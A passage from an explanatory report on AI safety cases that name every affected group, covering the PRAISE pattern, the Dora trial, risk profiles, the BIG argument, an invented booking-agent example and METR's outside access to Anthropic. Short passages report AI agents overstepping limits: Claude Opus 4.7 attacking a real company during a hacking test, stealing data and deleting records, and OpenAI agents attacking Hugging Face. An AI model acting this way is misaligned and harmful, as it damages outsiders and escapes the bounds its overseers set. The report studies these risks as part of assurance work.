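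SB 3444 might not have produced candid documents. Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk, so a frank description of a danger could have helped victims show that the developer had been reckless. The bill also protected a developer only if it followed its published protocol, which gave it a reason to promise as little as possible.

Lawmakers could bar the use of a developer's safety report as evidence in lawsuits for damages, instead of limiting the developer's liability. American law already does this for the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports, and airlines can still be liable for a crash. A similar rule for safety cases would let a developer admit its doubts while preserving victims' right to compensation. But victims might lose their best evidence of what the developer knew.

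## Safety cases that name everyone exposed: the York argument pattern and its relatives

Even an honest safety case can leave out the people most at risk if none of its claims mentions them. Researchers at the University of York and elsewhere have designed templates, called argument patterns, that require the author to name each affected group and state what it gains, what it risks and whether it had any choice.

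### A decision nobody could reasonably reject

York's pattern is called PRAISE, for "principles-based ethics assurance". Porter and colleagues developed it using the hypothetical taxi service from the railway station as their example. Its top claim is that using the system will be ethically acceptable for its intended purpose and setting. They define this to mean that nobody affected could reasonably reject the decision to deploy it. Anyone can object to anything, so "reasonably" limits the test to objections that people would still make if they wanted terms others could accept too.

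Four claims about benefit, harm, autonomy and justice support the top claim, with transparency in a supporting role.

The benefit claim is that the system does some good for each group that is supposed to gain from it. In the taxi example, these groups include passengers, local residents and the city council. For each group, the author states the kind of benefit, how likely it is and how much it matters to them. The author also has to keep checking that the benefit is real, for example by monitoring air quality if the company says residents will breathe cleaner air.

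The harm claim is that the system causes no unjustified harm. The safety case's author goes through the groups again and records the kind, likelihood and severity of each hazard. The hazards include injury, anxiety, lost work for human taxi drivers, and cameras that film people in the street. Porter and colleagues admit that nobody has settled how to measure some of these harms or how much of each is tolerable.

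The autonomy claim covers the people most directly in contact with the system. It requires that:

- the system doesn't push them into behaviour they wouldn't endorse
- it doesn't deceive or misinform them
- it responds to the facts they think are important
- they can give or refuse informed consent
- they can stop the system or get out of its way

A passenger travelling alone at night might not want the taxi to pick up a drunken stag party. Pedestrians can't realistically sign consent forms, so Porter and colleagues would let a trustworthy regulator consent for them.

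The justice claim, directly below the top claim, is that the benefits, remaining risks and limits on autonomy are fairly spread across everyone affected. To support it, the author compares the records from the other three claims and applies a version of Hansson's three-role test. No group may bear only risk. Anyone who bears a risk for little benefit must receive compensation, and nobody's autonomy may be unduly limited. If the developer can't meet these conditions by changing the system or its surroundings, it shouldn't deploy the system.

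The author must also show that the system doesn't deepen existing inequalities, for example by leaving disabled people without a taxi they can use. Finally, specialists and representatives of the affected groups discuss what remains and propose changes until they can all accept the result. In the taxi example, they might ask the council to publish its air quality data and the company to retrain human drivers.

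Transparency supports all of this, because people can't negotiate over risks they don't know about. It covers both how the system works and the decisions of the people who built it. The information has to be sufficient, true, relevant and understandable.

PRAISE is stricter than British safety law. When a workshop's ventilation blows fumes towards its neighbours, HSE's rule on transferred risk lets a large gain for the staff outweigh a smaller loss for the neighbours. Under PRAISE, neighbours who got no benefit from the ventilation could veto it unless the employer fitted a filter or gave them something in return.

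The rule that no one should bear risk without benefit faces the problem of paralysis, because applied strictly it would forbid even careful driving, which puts strangers at risk. One answer is that most people are sometimes drivers and sometimes pedestrians, so they impose similar risks on each other. An AI developer and a stranger whose website the developer's AI agent damages don't trade places in this way, so the stranger has a stronger claim to protection or compensation.

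### Four workshops on Dora

*Ethics in conversation* (Kaas, Porter and colleagues, 2023) describes the first trial of PRAISE on a real system, Dora. Dora is an automated assistant that telephones patients, most often after cataract surgery, and identifies those who need to speak to a clinician. At the time, 12 NHS trusts had commissioned Dora. In a review of 1,015 consecutive calls, 742 patients answered and completed the call, and 445 of them no longer needed an appointment with a clinician.

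The six authors applied the pattern themselves in four workshops. Three worked at York and three at Ufonia, the company that makes Dora. They had not yet involved patient representatives, frontline clinicians, hospital managers or regulators, but planned to do so next. They had some evidence of patients' views from an earlier study, in which 170 patients with an average age of 76 gave Dora a median score of 9 out of 10 when asked whether they would recommend it.

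The workshops found that existing safety work had considered risks to patients, hospitals and the company more thoroughly than risks to clinicians. This fits the NHS standards DCB0129 and DCB0160, which cover only harm to patients. Kaas and colleagues identified several ways in which Dora could make clinicians worse off:

- If Dora makes the routine calls, trainees get less practice.
- If it deals with the easy patients, clinicians may see only difficult ones and burn out faster.
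- It is unclear who is liable when a clinician wrongly follows Dora's recommendation, or wrongly ignores it.
- The hospital chooses Dora, so individual clinicians have little say.
- Once Dora has its list of patients, clinicians have less ability to intervene. Dora might be calling 80 people at the same time.

Dora was also supposed to benefit clinicians by freeing them from repetitive work, but the workshops cast doubt on this. Whether clinicians use the time for training or just see more patients depends on the hospital. Clinicians might therefore carry responsibility for a system they didn't choose and can't easily stop, much like the doctors who check an AI note-taker's drafts.

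Dora's effect on patients was mixed. It isn't suitable for people who can't speak English or who have some cognitive impairments. But it frees appointments, and one hospital service aimed to cut the average wait for follow-up from six weeks to three or four, so patients who can't use Dora might still benefit from it. Kaas and colleagues suggested offering patients a human call or a number to ring with concerns, clarifying who is responsible for mistakes, and giving clinicians more training opportunities.

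They provisionally concluded that Dora didn't clearly leave any group in an unacceptable position, provided the limits on patients' and clinicians' autonomy were not "undue". They left open whether those limits were undue. Half the people who reached this conclusion worked for the company, so it carries less weight.

The trial is decent evidence that PRAISE helps people notice a group they would otherwise neglect. But it didn't compare PRAISE with anything else, and an hour with a few frontline clinicians might have revealed the same problems. It also didn't test whether the suggested changes made anyone better off.

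### Ten ways to favour somebody

PRAISE asks whether the overall result is fair. Menon and Alexander concentrate on a narrower question, which is whose risk a developer chose to reduce when several designs were all ALARP. The workshop's two fans posed that choice, and the employer could make it without telling anyone. Menon and Alexander would have a developer of driverless cars record such choices as "risk profiles". They describe ten:

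| Risk profile | What the developer reduces first |
|---|---|
| Likelihood | The most common harms, even if they are less serious |
| Severity | Rare disasters, such as crashes involving many cars |
| Exposure | Harm to a chosen group, such as children |
| Local | Harm near the car |
| Global | Harm further away, such as congestion outside the service area |
| Time-critical | Immediate harm, ahead of harm that appears later |
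| Long-term benefit | Total risk over many years, even if risk rises at first |
| Risk causes | Harm from a particular cause, such as hacking |
| Fairness in improvement | Every risk, by a similar amount |
| Fairness in outcome | The highest risks, until all are at a similar level |

Two companies can respond to the same technical problem in opposite ways. Suppose driverless cars are allowed to operate only in a city centre, but their routes affect traffic in the suburbs. A company with a local profile might ignore the suburbs because it knows little about the roads there and feels little obligation to the residents. A company with a global profile might try to keep traffic away from the suburbs because the residents get no benefit from the cars.

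Menon and Alexander deliberately let developers give selfish reasons. A company worried about its reputation might want fewer accidents of any kind and so choose a steady driving style that prevents common minor collisions but means the car occasionally fails to detect an object. A template limited to noble motives would hide this reasoning. The developer still has to justify the choice against legal, social and ethical norms, and trace it through to the car's design. If the company puts passengers ahead of pedestrians, it must tell both groups that it has done so.

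Telling pedestrians about the risk doesn't by itself protect them, since they can't choose which cars drive past. But a regulator could use the information, and a company might hesitate to make a choice it would have to explain in public. A profile records only what the developer intended. To learn whether pedestrians are actually safer, a regulator would need crash figures for each group, like those Waymo publishes.

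### The BIG argument

PRAISE and the risk profiles both assume a particular use, so neither fits a general-purpose model by itself. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, try to connect arguments about a model with arguments about its use, as in the modular safety case that McDermid, Jia and Habli proposed. BIG stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded". The safety case has up to four parts:

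- an ethics argument at the top, for which PRAISE provides the pattern
- an argument that the whole system is safe in its setting, including the people who operate it
- an argument about any AI model trained for a specific purpose, such as recognising pedestrians
- an argument about any general-purpose model the system uses

Each part of the argument supports the one above, so a reader should be able to trace a harm someone could suffer down to a decision about training. Habli and colleagues illustrate this with software that recommends treatment for sepsis. Sudden large changes in the dose of one drug can seriously harm patients. The original model recommended such a change in 35 percent of cases, compared with 3 percent for clinicians treating the same patients. The developers then changed the training to penalise sudden changes, and the model's rate fell to 8 percent.

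The part on general-purpose models is the least developed. Its main claim is that the model's capabilities "do not cause unacceptable outcomes", and the safety case's author must define what is unacceptable. That definition could again leave out harm to outsiders. If the author counts only disasters, the claim could be true of a model that empties thousands of small businesses' bank accounts one at a time. The ethics argument at the top should reveal the omission, provided the safety case includes that argument.

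Habli and colleagues consider work on large-scale dangers essential, but they criticise recent research on frontier safety cases for covering almost nothing else.

### A booking agent and the guesthouses

An invented example shows what such a safety case might look like. A travel company offers an AI agent, built on a frontier developer's model, that books rooms through guesthouses' own websites. The agent handles 1 million requests a year. Sometimes it reserves rooms at two guesthouses so that the traveller can choose later, then fails to cancel one of the bookings.

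The travel company is the deployer, and the travellers are its users. The guesthouse owners are third parties, with no contract with either the travel company or the model's developer. The core of the safety case could be a table like this:

| Group | Hazard | Benefit received | Consent | Who controls the hazard | Residual risk | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | A charge for a room they didn't want | Saved time | Given at sign-up | Travel company | Low | Travel company, through refunds |
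| Travel company's staff | Blame and extra work when the agent goes wrong | Fewer routine bookings | Limited, since managers chose the agent | Travel company | Unknown until someone asks them | Staff, unless the company hires more |
| Website owners | Rooms that look booked but stay empty | Perhaps some extra bookings | None | Travel company and model developer | £72,000 a year in lost sales | Website owners |
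| Wider public | Fewer rooms to book; rarely, an agent that breaks into a computer system | Little or none | None | Travel company and model developer | Low for rooms, uncertain for break-ins | Whoever suffers the loss, unless a court or insurer shifts it |

The £72,000 comes from the following assumptions. The agent leaves an unwanted booking in 0.2 percent of requests, or 2,000 a year. In 200 of these cases, the guesthouse charges the traveller £80 for not turning up. In the other 1,800 it collects nothing, and it could have sold half of those rooms to someone else:

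900 × £80 = £72,000

The claim that nobody loses money because of an unwanted booking holds for users, because the travel company refunds all 200 charges and has the records to prove it, but it fails for website owners, who lose £72,000 and get nothing back. If the claim had been only that no user loses money, the same evidence would have fully supported it, and a reviewer would have had no reason to ask about guesthouses.

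The travel company might reply that the agent also brings the guesthouses new customers. This would count as a benefit if the company could show that these travellers wouldn't have booked anyway. Even then, the new customers might go to large guesthouses near the station while small ones elsewhere lost bookings. The company might then have to split the "website owners" row in two, because a single row would hide this risk transfer, just as an average would.

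The last column of the table matters for the agent's design as well as for who gets compensation. Suppose the company could prevent 90 percent of unwanted bookings by letting the agent hold only one room at a time, at a cost of £40,000 a year in slower service. This would save the company only £14,400 in refunds, so it has no financial reason to make the change. But the change would also save the guesthouses £64,800, bringing the total saving to £79,200, well above the cost. If the company had promised to compensate the owners, both savings would be its own, and it would have a financial reason to make the change.

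The company could instead write that owners are free to block AI agents from their websites. That would transfer the hazard to people who may not know that the agent exists. Under the railway rule on hazard transfer, the hazard would stay open until the owners had assessed it and agreed to accept it. An owner who blocked every agent would also turn away genuine customers.

The company can't fill in the second row from its own records. Managers may assume that staff welcome an agent that takes over routine bookings, as people assumed Dora would relieve clinicians. The staff might say they now spend all day apologising to angry guesthouse owners.

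The break-in in the last row is unlikely but plausible. In one of the incidents Anthropic disclosed in 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of the fictional target in its hacking test. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Anthropic considers this behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. A travel company could cite that judgement, but it would also need evidence about what its own agent does when a website blocks it.

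### Who can challenge the argument

Guesthouse owners are probably the best people to challenge the claim about unwanted bookings, since they know how many guests fail to arrive. They could do so only if the travel company published the table, gave them somewhere to send objections and had to respond. The people at RAF Kinloss could have corrected the Nimrod safety case's estimate of fuel leaks in the same way.

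But an owner can't judge whether a frontier model is likely to break into a computer system. That takes specialists with access to the developer's evidence. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees roughly the same access as its own risk assessment staff. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, they have company computers, office space and access to internal systems. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or details of the models' architecture.

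METR can publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. These terms are considerably better than those OpenAI set for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

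METR is the only organisation with this level of access. Anthropic has two lower tiers:

| Tier | What evaluators can see | Can they publish without approval? |
|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | No |
| Second | More information | Yes, apart from limited removals |
| Third (METR) | Roughly what Anthropic's risk staff see | Yes, apart from limited removals |

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report. Anthropic is also in early talks with Hugging Face. If the talks succeed, Hugging Face, which another developer's agents attacked, could help examine Anthropic.

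Outside review had already proved useful. METR criticised the evidence in the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report, but not the conclusion that the risk was very low, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public version. A reviewer who checked only the conclusion would have missed the problems with the evidence.

The prospect of review also helped uncover another incident. Anthropic reported three incidents after its first search for break-ins during hacking tests. While gathering material for METR's separate investigation, it found a set of records that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January 2026.

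Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison makes the arrangement sound more independent than it is, because a bank doesn't choose its examiners. Experts told Reuters that this lack of independence concerned them. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, although Anthropic later became more open in its talks.

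The size of the team is another weakness. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He still prefers the arrangement to having none, and wants the team to grow as the models become more capable. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week and hoped other developers would follow. OpenAI has promised something similar, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

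METR's access does little for the guesthouse owners directly. Its staff are there to study the risks of Anthropic's models, not to represent a particular group of people, and the announced terms don't let them stop a release. But if METR published evidence that a model often leaves tasks unfinished on other people's websites, a travel company would find it harder to leave the owners out of its table.

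### Fairness has no agreed measure

PRAISE's central claim is that risks and benefits are fairly spread, but there is no agreed way to measure this. Kaas and colleagues acknowledge that they have no common scale for comparing a patient's health with a clinician's skills, let alone either with a loss of autonomy. The ten risk profiles don't solve the problem, because two of them describe different kinds of fairness that can lead to different designs.

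Some unfair arrangements are easy to identify without measuring gains and losses on a common scale. The guesthouse owners lose sales because of a mistake that benefits somebody else, and anyone can see this without deciding how many saved minutes for a traveller are worth one lost sale. PRAISE works best on cases like this. It helps much less when every group gains something and bears some risk, as with a driverless car that would save more passengers but benefit pedestrians less. People would still have to argue about whether that is fair, though PRAISE would make the trade-off clear.

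A strict reading of PRAISE could also keep a very valuable AI system off the market. If a system would save thousands of patients but leave a few strangers slightly worse off with no benefit, the pattern requires the developer to compensate those strangers or withhold it. Compensation will usually be cheap compared with the benefit. If the developer can't identify the strangers, it could pay into a fund for anyone who later proves a loss.

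### The public can't all take part

No table can list everyone a general-purpose system might affect. Porter and colleagues ask whether a safety case should include the people who mine the metals for the system's computers, the people who label its training data, and people not yet born. They say a narrow scope keeps the work manageable but warn that it can become "wilful myopia".

A developer also cannot consult everyone it lists. Representatives can speak for some groups and a regulator for others, but either may misrepresent them. For example, a trade association dominated by hotel chains might accept terms that ruin small guesthouses. Porter and colleagues want the most vulnerable groups to be adequately represented, and they want an independent person, such as an ethicist, to keep powerful parties from taking over the discussion.

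A developer could also add a row for people it hasn't identified. It couldn't list the hazards they face, but it could say how it would detect harm to them, how they could complain and what money it has set aside. OpenAI didn't know beforehand that its agents would attack Hugging Face, but a row like this would have made it ask how it would detect an attack on anyone.

### The developer still writes it

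Under all three patterns, the developer still writes the safety case, chooses the groups, estimates the risks and decides whom to invite. A careless company could write "Low" in every row of a table as easily as the Nimrod's project team rated H73 "Tolerable". Porter and colleagues say that PRAISE is not a checklist to work through mechanically, but a developer could still use it that way.

Naming a group still helps, because a "Low" rating is a claim that a guesthouse owner, a reviewer or a court can test. If the rating turns out to be wrong, the developer can't easily say it never thought about guesthouses. But this helps only if outsiders can read the table and somebody has the power to reject it. In Britain's offshore industry, HSE could refuse a safety case that didn't protect the crew. No regulator has an equivalent power over frontier developers to protect the people their agents affect.

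### Little use on frontier models so far

Nobody appears to have published a full application of any of these patterns to a frontier model. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Principles-Based Ethics Assurance (PRAISE)*, York's own page on the method, lists only the Dora trial. The version of Dora tested had a narrow task and used a custom system to interpret what patients said. Menon and Alexander illustrated their profiles with hypothetical driving decisions and left a working case study for later.

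The BIG argument comes closest. Habli and colleagues use a test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet by the British and American AI safety institutes to illustrate the evidence needed in an argument about a general-purpose model. The test showed that people could get past the model's safeguards and get help with harmful requests. But this is one piece of evidence for one part of a safety case, and Habli and colleagues say case studies on actual AI systems are urgently needed. Anthropic's Risk Reports weigh the company's benefits against its risks, but not separately for each group.

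A developer would have trouble completing PRAISE for a model as a whole, because the pattern requires a particular purpose and setting. But the developer's own safety tests have both. When OpenAI ran ExploitGym, it knew the purpose, the setting, the model and which safeguards it had switched off. It could have filled in a table for that test in an afternoon, with a row for companies whose systems the agents might reach if the sandbox failed. That row would have had almost nothing under benefit and consent, and completing it would have required OpenAI to record who would bear the harm.
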